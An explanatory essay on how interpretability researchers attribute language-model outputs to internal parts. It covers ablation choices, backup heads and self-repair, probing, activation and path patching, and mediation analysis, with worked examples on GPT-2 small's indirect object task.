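# Causal attribution in mechanistic interpretability: ablation, intervention and the problem of realisation

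## What it means to say that part of a network caused its output

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network, not just its inputs and outputs. Many of the field's results are causal claims. Researchers report that a certain neuron, or a certain pattern of numbers, caused a language model to give its answer, and they support the claim with an experiment in which they removed or replaced that part of the running network and the answer changed. Networks are very convenient to experiment on because anyone with a copy can look up every number in it, overwrite any of them and run the same input again. It is less clear what a changed answer proves, partly because researchers most want to attribute outputs to things that nobody built as parts, such as a representation of truth.

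### Weights, activations and the running sum

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A neuron is the smallest unit with its own activation. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

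Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes what proportion of information to take from that position and each earlier one, then combines the information in those proportions. The layer also contains a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, is popular with interpretability researchers because it is tiny by present standards.

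Neither the heads nor the MLP replace the list that comes in. They compute an update and add it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer n as

h_n = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_n + M_n)

where h_0 is the initial list, A_k is the summed output of the heads in layer k, and M_k is the output of that layer's MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which for any one input is close to multiplying everything by a common factor.) Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts it into one score per token, the token's logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

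Causal attribution to a single term in the sum is difficult because the terms are not independent. A_2 depends on a total that already contains A_1, so removing A_1 to see what the output would have been without it also changes A_2, and possibly everything after it.

### A task with a right answer

The recurring example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule solves it: list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

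Wang and colleagues score the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means that the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. The researchers generated over 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. On these, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to tokens that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those tokens, and it doesn't change if a head raises both names' logits equally. An experiment that uses this measure therefore finds the parts that favour one name over the other, but misses any that only make a name likely at this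 point in the sentence.

A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together produce one behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task consists of 26 attention heads. Other researchers build circuits out of features.

### Features as directions

Attention heads and neurons are components defined by the network's design. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this name has occurred before", and it can't be located from the design alone. Single neurons often don't correspond to single features, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually identify a feature with a direction in the space of activations. If h is an activation and the direction is given by v, a list of numbers as long as h, the strength of the feature is the readout v·h, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding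 the results.

If an activation has two entries, h = (3, 1), the readout along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The readout uses both entries, so neither entry is the feature by itself. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

Researchers can fit a direction to labelled examples. Without labels, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few directions. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, points out that this yields a description of the activations but does not show that the description is the only one, or that the original network computes with those directions.

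In philosophical terms, a feature supervenes on its activations. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first cannot change without a change in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy may differ from the original in price and in who painted it, but not in the arrangement of colours on the canvas, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. Similarly, the readout 2.6 cannot change unless h does. But h can change a good deal without changing the readout. For example, the activation (1, 2.5) also gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.6. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), an article on assessing AI consciousness, describes the same one-way relation between an algorithm and the machinery that runs it.

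Supervenience means only that two things vary together in this way. Realisation is a stronger relation because the higher-level state consists in the lower-level one on a given occasion. *Realization Relations in Metaphysics* (Baysan, 2015) describes the higher-level state as depending on its realiser, which necessitates it. Here (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) both realise the same feature value. Baysan also reports the common view that realisation, unlike typical causation, holds at a single time. The activation (3, 1) does not occur first and then produce a readout of 2.6.

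### Setting a part to a new value

To say that a part caused the output is to say more than that the two go together. The notation for the difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Write p(y | h) for the probability of output y given that the activation happens to be h. Write p(y | do(h := h̃)) for the probability of y when someone reaches in and sets the activation to h̃, overriding whatever the earlier layers computed, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention. For the running example, the effect of an intervention on one sentence is

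effect = LD with do(h := h̃) − LD without it

If overwriting one head's output moves the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.0, the effect is −2.5. This effect is specific to that head, that input sentence and the replacement value h̃. A different h̃ may give a different effect, and much of the disagreement over methods is about which value to use.

Behind the notation stands an account of causation that Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, take from the philosopher James Woodward. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay as they are. This suits networks well as long as X is a component. For a feature there is an extra step, because nobody can set a readout except by setting activations. The usual recipe moves the activation along v and no further.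 If v has length 1, as (0.6, 0.8) does, then

h̃ = h + (c − v·h) v

gives the feature the new value c. With c = 0, the activation (3, 1) becomes (1.44, −1.08). The activation (4, −3) would have put the readout at zero too, so "set the feature to zero" does not describe a single experiment until one adds a rule for choosing among the activations that fit.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows that changing a given activation changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but it does not establish that one has found *the* mechanism.

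### Information that is there and information that the network uses

Before interventions became common, the standard tool was the probe, a small model fit to a network's activations to predict some property of the input. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

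A probe can recover information from a model even when that information is useless for the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' activations with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In models that started from random vectors, accuracy was only 60 to 63%.

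This shows that the models did not need tense, but they may still have used it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use directly in the language model BERT. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. Probes could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Deleting fine-grained parts of speech reduced it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop is due to the number of directions removed, but deleting the same number at random left accuracy at 56.5%. Across the six properties they studied, a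 probe's accuracy did not predict how much accuracy BERT lost. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may have already used the phrase information in layers before the one where they deleted it.

A probe can mislead even about information that the network does use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted directions to the person's birth year. To test each direction, they swapped the value along it in one person's activation for another person's and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The direction from ordinary least squares decoded the year best on the data used for fitting, but swapping along it left the squared error against the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A regularised probe, whose fitting penalises large weights, decoded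 worse on those data, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1. A direction they optimised for the swap itself cut it to 6.4.

This happens because least squares weights each independent direction of variation by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Where activations hardly vary, the divisor is tiny, so even a slight accidental covariance produces a very large weight. Regularisation prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor. Testing on new data exposes the bad probe in Llama, where its error rises sharply, but not in general. In a much smaller transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the regularised probe's error on unseen sequences and still had almost no influence on the output.

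The gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output is often one of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then used a sparse autoencoder to break up its activations into features. Removing features that both aligned with a truth probe and strongly affected the model's answer flipped 10.5% of answers on average. Removing the same number of features that only aligned with the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some effect, but alignment with the probe was a poor way to find the features that changed the answer.

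### Two questions about a successful experiment

Suppose a researcher sets the readout along v to zero, and the model's output changes from "Mary" to "John". We would naturally say that the feature was a cause of "Mary".

It is unclear whether the feature caused anything beyond what its activations caused. The researcher changed the feature by changing the activations from (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08). The later layers compute only with those numbers, so the numbers are enough to determine the output. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) raises the same puzzle about whether the activity of a computer's chip or the video player makes a video play. Woodward's test is awkward to apply here because it involves changing the feature while everything else stays the same, which supervenience rules out if "everything else" includes the activations. Running the network again will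 not remove the difficulty, because it concerns what should count as a cause.

Experiments can help establish whether a researcher can change the feature without changing others. Suppose the network also represents a second feature along the direction (1, 0), whose readout is the activation's first number. The intervention that took the first feature from 2.6 to 0 also took this one from 3 to 1.44, and either change might have turned "Mary" into "John". If the second feature had been along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to v, its readout would have stayed at 1.8. But networks may well represent more features than an activation has numbers, which researchers call superposition, and then the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

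## What removing a part shows: ablation, redundancy and self-repair

The simplest way to test whether a part of a network matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. This is called ablation, and it resembles lesion studies in neurology, which infer what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after it is injured. Unlike neurologists, interpretability researchers can remove any part exactly, restore it and repeat the run. But in both fields, the effect of removing a part may not reveal its function. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor from a radio may make it howl, but this doesn't mean the resistor's function was to suppress howling. Comparing the two fields, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that manipulating circuits can link structure to behaviour, but that understanding the system also requires an account of the behaviour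 itself and of the algorithm behind it.

### Four replacement values

Removing an activation means replacing it with another value, because the later layers still need an input. There are four common choices for the replacement, where h(x) is the part's activation on input x.

| Ablation | Replacement h̃ | What the drop in performance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the cost when the part adds nothing to the running sum |
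| Mean | average of h(x′) over a set of reference inputs x′ | the cost when the part supplies what those inputs have in common, and nothing specific to x |
| Resample | h(x′) for one x′ drawn at random | the cost when the part supplies information about some other input |
| Optimal | a*, the best constant for the task | the least cost at which the network could do without the part's information about x |

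For the optimal constant, let L(x, a) measure how far the network's prediction on x moves when a replaces h(x). Then

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(x, a) over the task's inputs

Researchers search for a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a variant that minimises the error on the task instead of the change in the prediction.

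Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the method because ablation can do more than delete what a part carried about the input. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A resampled activation, for example, might carry the name "Alice" into the sentence about Mary and John. All four methods delete everything the part carried about the input, so any harm to performance beyond that caused by the optimal constant must come from spoofing. For the median head or MLP of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much harm as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Most of the harm measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may convey some false information.

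Setting a part's output to zero is an especially poor way to remove it when later layers rely on its usual output. For this reason, Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with their means. One name occurs twice in every sentence of their task, and an average over those sentences would have kept that information, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too harsh, because a circuit had to include more components to keep performing well when everything outside it was set to zero.

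*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all replacement values on one scale. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, then 6 is a dose of +1, 2 is a dose of −1, and the midpoint, 4, which favours neither, is a dose of 0. A replacement value v therefore has a dose of (v − 4)/2. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron twice as far towards "false" as the false statement does. If 4 is also the average over the whole dataset, mean ablation is neutral for this pair of statements, but for another pair, with activations of 5.2 and 5.0, the same 4 is a dose of −11. Researchers who use a standard ablation do not choose the dose, and it differs from one input to the next.

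### What follows from a drop, and from no drop

Even without spoofing, a drop in output after removing a part doesn't show that the part produces the output, because a part can be necessary for a task without doing anything specific to it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the indirect object task when they knocked out any single MLP except the first. Everything later in the network builds on what the first MLP adds to each token, so the failure after removing it shows that the task needs this MLP, not that this MLP picks the name.

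A part can also contribute to a task even if removing it causes no drop in performance. In the same experiments, knocking out any one of the other eleven MLPs did little harm, but knocking out all eleven left the model unable to do the task.

### Two gates

Suppose two parts, A and B, are both active and together produce a logit difference of 4. In an OR gate either part alone is enough to produce the 4, while an AND gate needs both. The last row shows, for comparison, a network that adds 2 from each part.

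| | Both on | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Sum of the two single drops | Shapley value of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| AND | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 and 2 |
| Addition | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 |

In the OR gate, ablating either part alone leaves the output unchanged, so neither part is credited, even though ablating both removes the output. In the AND gate, ablating either part removes all 4 logits, so each part is credited with all 4 and the attributions sum to twice the total.

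Shapley values, which come from game theory, correct the arithmetic by giving the parts credits that sum to the total. To calculate them, we start with both parts removed, restore them one at a time, and credit each with the rise in output when it returns. We then average each part's credit over the possible orders. In the OR gate, the part restored first gets 4 and the second gets 0. In the AND gate, the first gets 0 and the second gets 4. Each part therefore averages 2 in both gates.

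But the three rows now look the same. Shapley values hide whether the parts can replace each other, need each other or work independently. The interaction keeps that information:

interaction = drop from removing both − drop from removing A − drop from removing B

It is 4 for the OR gate, −4 for the AND gate and 0 for addition. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley method averages over a large sample of subsets instead.

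Even the full table of outcomes can't show whether B contributes to the output or is only a backup for A. Suppose B is inactive while A is active and switches on only when A is removed. The outputs are the same as in the OR row, so B gets a Shapley value of 2 for an output to which it contributed nothing. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring B's activation as well as the network's output.

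### Backup heads

GPT-2 small has parts much like this. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. The researchers ablated these three heads and found that others did the copying instead. They named the others "backup name movers".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how backups compensate for removed name movers. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A part's direct contribution is what its own output adds to the score through the final weights, excluding its influence on other parts. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals, which is an OR interaction.

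Gong and colleagues also proved that no amount of testing parts one at a time in the intact network is guaranteed to find a backup. For example, suppose the output is the larger of A = 4 and B = 3, and N = 3 is a part with no connection to the output. Nudging or removing either B or N leaves the output unchanged. The difference between them appears only after A is removed, because the output is then 3 and depends entirely on B.

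Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, with and without the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. On other groups of heads, the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

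### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers, this lowered the score of the leading answer by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers. A later attention layer would contribute more, and late MLPs, which normally push down the leading answer's score, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the loss.

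This model was trained without dropout, a technique that favours redundancy by switching off random units during training, so dropout cannot explain the redundancy here. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network even without dropout, which would have the same effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. Their measure is

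self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a prediction's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's lost contribution, so removing a head that had supported the prediction improved it.

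Some of this "repair" comes from rescaling, without any other part compensating. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before applying the final weights. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the scale rises by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

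They traced another share to neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier parts. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

In their view, the search for circuits can still work despite self-repair, because it only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance rarely changes how they are classified, though parts near the borderline may be misclassified.

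### Repair or released opposition

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that cancellation is the explanation. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found in each model one or two core neurons that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose λ at those neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. A reserve that switches on in an emergency should contribute a constant amount until the signal fails, then more. Instead the contributions followed straight lines:

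contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" and γ are constants for each direction. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, so the direction's support for the verdict grew steadily as the core signal shrank. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the range. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these parts already oppose the core signal before ablation, and that removing the signal removes that opposition rather than recruiting the parts.

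This is good evidence against an emergency switch, at least for true-or-false verdicts and for directions that the researchers selected because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth. It is weaker evidence against a backup. The eight backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured already favoured the right name, taken together, before any ablation. So their "opposition" can only mean that they add less when the name movers add more, which could also be true of a good reserve.

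The most recent measurements keep the two kinds of response apart. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result exactly:

harm at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − rescaling

The suppression heads here lower the score of whatever name earlier heads have promoted. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the network recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 of this, other heads and MLPs 0.51, and rescaling 0.14. The identified suppression heads therefore account for only a third of the repair, but this does not refute Ahmad and colleagues, because the 0.51 may also include parts with negative slopes.

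Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data. When they removed a contribution of 0.5 logits, the smallest model (410 million parameters) compensated for slightly more than the full amount. In the largest (12 billion), the removal still lowered the output by 0.38 logits. One reason is that the small model normally suppresses the correct name by about 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large model has less suppression to lift.

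To confirm that the responding heads caused the repair, the researchers froze their outputs at the values from the intact run. In the smallest model, an ablation that removed 0.80 logits had slightly improved the output when no heads were frozen. With the suppression and backup heads frozen, the same ablation made the output 0.73 logits worse. In the large model, freezing the backup heads raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, so they too had been compensating for some of the damage.

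The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters made up for only about a third of the loss, compared with 70% in the similarly sized model of McGrath and colleagues. The two experiments differ in task, in replacement value and in whether they removed heads or whole layers, so the lower figure does not establish that ablation becomes trustworthy in big models. Researchers have no standard way to correct an ablation for self-repair.

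### One feature and fifteen

A small ablation effect doesn't necessarily mean that anything has compensated. Munigety (2026, *From Correlation to Cause*) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found, for each of 16 names, a feature that activates strongly when that name is the right answer. Ablating one feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 for its own name and had almost no effect for other names. Ablating fifteen of the features together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still preferred the right name in 98.4% of cases. Munigety infers that the network has redundant pathways.

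The model may have redundant features, but this experiment is not good evidence for them. The ten features that Munigety lists belong to ten different names, so a sentence whose answer is "Mary" loses its Mary feature along with many features for other names. Even without any redundancy, the expected drop would be about 0.67 logits, too small to overturn a margin of 3.71. Accuracy was already 98.4% after the first ablation. A test for redundancy would have to remove several features that support the same name.

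### Overdetermined outputs and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the trouble with ablation to the theory of causation behind it. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the breaking depends on neither throw, because either rock would have broken the bottle without the other. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the OR gate is an example. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, it is a case of preemption. Mueller classifies the backup heads as preemption.

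Mueller holds that in preemption a simple ablation detects the active cause and misses only the backup. This is true when the backup only partly compensates for the loss of the active part, but if it compensates fully, the output doesn't change and the ablation misses both.

Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run gets around this. Removing the name movers then shows how much they contributed to the answer in that run, whereas ordinary ablation shows how the network performs without them when the backups can compensate. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acted or with the parts that would have compensated, and suggest using the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation. Roughly, the theory lets one hold some variables fixed while testing whether the effect depends on another, as the freezing experiments do.

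Mueller also argues that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A toy model from McGrath and colleagues has the same structure, with y = x + f and f = −x. Changing x changes f, and changing f alone changes y, but changing x leaves y at zero.

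A search that keeps only parts whose removal changes the output will therefore miss some of the steps by which a network builds an important feature. Mueller gives an example from the small model Pythia-70M, where a previously identified circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "next in the sequence" with nothing leading into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final output, he found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. This method also produces a much larger graph, including features that have more to do with the sample of text than with counting.

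One reply is that missing a few causes is acceptable when searching a huge network. Mueller answers that the misses may not be random, since networks may represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Another reply is that effects in the stories about rocks and hikers are all-or-nothing, whereas effects in networks come in degrees, so removing a partly redundant component still has a reduced effect. Mueller responds that researchers usually keep only effects above some threshold, which a reduced effect may not reach.

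The second reply is still fairly strong. Mueller concedes that when parts have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each part is detectable. He also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Removing the three name movers still caused a drop of 0.28 logits. The experiments establish partial redundancy, which makes single ablations underestimate a part's effect more often than they miss it altogether.

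Testing every combination of parts is impossible, so Mueller recommends searching greedily through sets of parts and also running the reverse experiment, injecting a high activation into an inactive part. When both inputs of the OR gate are off, switching on either one produces the full 4 logits, so the reverse test finds both causes that single ablations miss. The reverse test misses both causes in the AND gate, where single ablations find them.

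## What replacing a part shows: activation patching, circuits and feature graphs

Ablating a head removes everything it was carrying, including information irrelevant to the question under study. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with its value on another chosen input, and so tests only for information on which the two inputs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that handle the language. Neither patch will find parts that handle what its two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer should be a place.

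### Patching the running example

For the sentence about Mary and John, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on an altered sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. Save the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence, where the right answer is Mary, and record the logit difference.
3. Run the original again, but overwrite one chosen activation with its saved value. Everything later in the network recomputes as usual.
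4. Compare the logit differences from steps 2 and 3.

Wang and colleagues did this with the outputs of four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small. The logit difference, averaged over many sentences, fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so John now had the higher logit. Running the model on the altered sentences should give about −3.55, because they are the same kind of sentence with the two names' roles exchanged. Copying the four heads' outputs therefore produced nearly all of the change expected from altering the sentence itself.

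They also varied the altered sentence and found out what information these heads carry. One signal is which name occurs twice, and another is where that name first occurs. The table gives the logit difference after patching in outputs with each combination of these signals.

| Repeated name according to the patched outputs | Correct position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| John (correct) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
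| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up. With p = 1 for the correct position and −1 for the swapped one, and t = 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows,

LD ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

The table also shows the effect of spoofing. Swapping in an unrelated name causes a loss of 1.10 logits, while swapping in "Mary", which gives the later heads misleading input, causes a loss of 1.78.

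These experiments replaced the whole output of each head. Replacing only the part of that output along one direction is riskier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that the direction may combine a component that carries the information with an unrelated component that affects the model's output.

### Two directions of patching

Copying altered values into the original run, as above, is called noising, and copying original values into the altered run to see whether "Mary" comes back is called denoising. Researchers often describe noising as a test of whether a part is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda use these terms too, but warn that neither result implies the other. In one of their examples, which uses an OR gate and an AND gate, each direction of patching finds the parts that the other misses.

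Their other example is a chain. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because a head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The altered prompt is two random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's initial representation breaks the completion, but of these four, only denoising the neuron restores it. The neuron's saved value comes from a run in which everything before it was intact, so it already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing.

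A part that passes the denoising test is sufficient only in a weak sense. Its value may depend on many earlier parts, and the altered run supplies everything the two prompts have in common. If restoring a head's original value makes the model complete "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "Germany", the rest of the network was already set to name a country.

Noising is also an unreliable test of necessity, because it can miss a part that has a backup and can exaggerate a part's importance by inserting misleading values. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a claim of necessity is about what would have happened on a specific input without the part, and that this is not well defined until one specifies what else stays fixed. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards supporting such a claim.

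The usual metric, the logit difference, can also mislead in denoising. It starts at about −3.55 in the altered run, so a patch that breaks the network and leaves both names equally likely would raise it to 0 and look like half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each name's score separately, though they still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Probabilities are worse for comparing parts because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

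### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind these experiments is mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues with popularising mediation analysis in interpretability by using it to score neurons and attention heads.

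Consider a network with an early head A, a later head B and an output y:

b = 2a

y = a + b + ab

Suppose a is 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one.

| Run | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Altered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered, with B's original value (denoising) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Original, with B's altered value (noising) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total effect of A is 5, the change in y when a goes from 0 to 1 and B responds. The direct effect is 1, the change in y when a goes from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0. The indirect effect is 2, the change in y when a stays at 0 but b takes the value it would have if a were 1.

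The direct and indirect effects add up to only 3. The other 2 comes from the product ab, which depends on both heads. Denoising B leaves this product out and gives 2, but noising B removes it and gives 5 − 1 = 4. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slaying the Hydra* that, in mediation analysis, denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising the total indirect effect. Without the product, both would be 2, and the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total. So when denoising and noising a part give different effects, the part interacts with something else.

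### Following one path

Patching a head A changes everything that depends on A, so it can't show whether A affects the output only through another component B or affects it directly while B amplifies the signal. Path patching can, because it changes only what A sends to one chosen receiver.

Wang and colleagues first run both sentences and save all activations. They then rerun the original sentence with A at its altered value and every other head frozen at its original value, and record what the receiver would compute. Finally, they run the original sentence again and overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value. In the toy network, patching the path from A to y gives 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, a drop of 3. Patching the path from A to B gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, a drop of 4. The drops add up to more than the total effect of 5 because both include the loss of the product.

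Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components are frozen. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so the direct effect they measure from a head to the output includes any influence that passes through MLPs.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for each part, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with a small change in each activation:

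estimated effect = (h̃ − h) × gradient of LD at h

This needs a run on each input and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all activations at once. The estimate is exact if the logit difference changes linearly between h and h̃.

The gradient estimate can fail badly if the function saturates. Suppose the logit difference is LD = 4 × min(h, 1), where h is the activation, so raising h above 1 has no effect. If h is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers the logit difference by 4. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. If we use the gradient on the altered input instead, it is 4, and the estimated size of the effect is 4 × 3 = 12.

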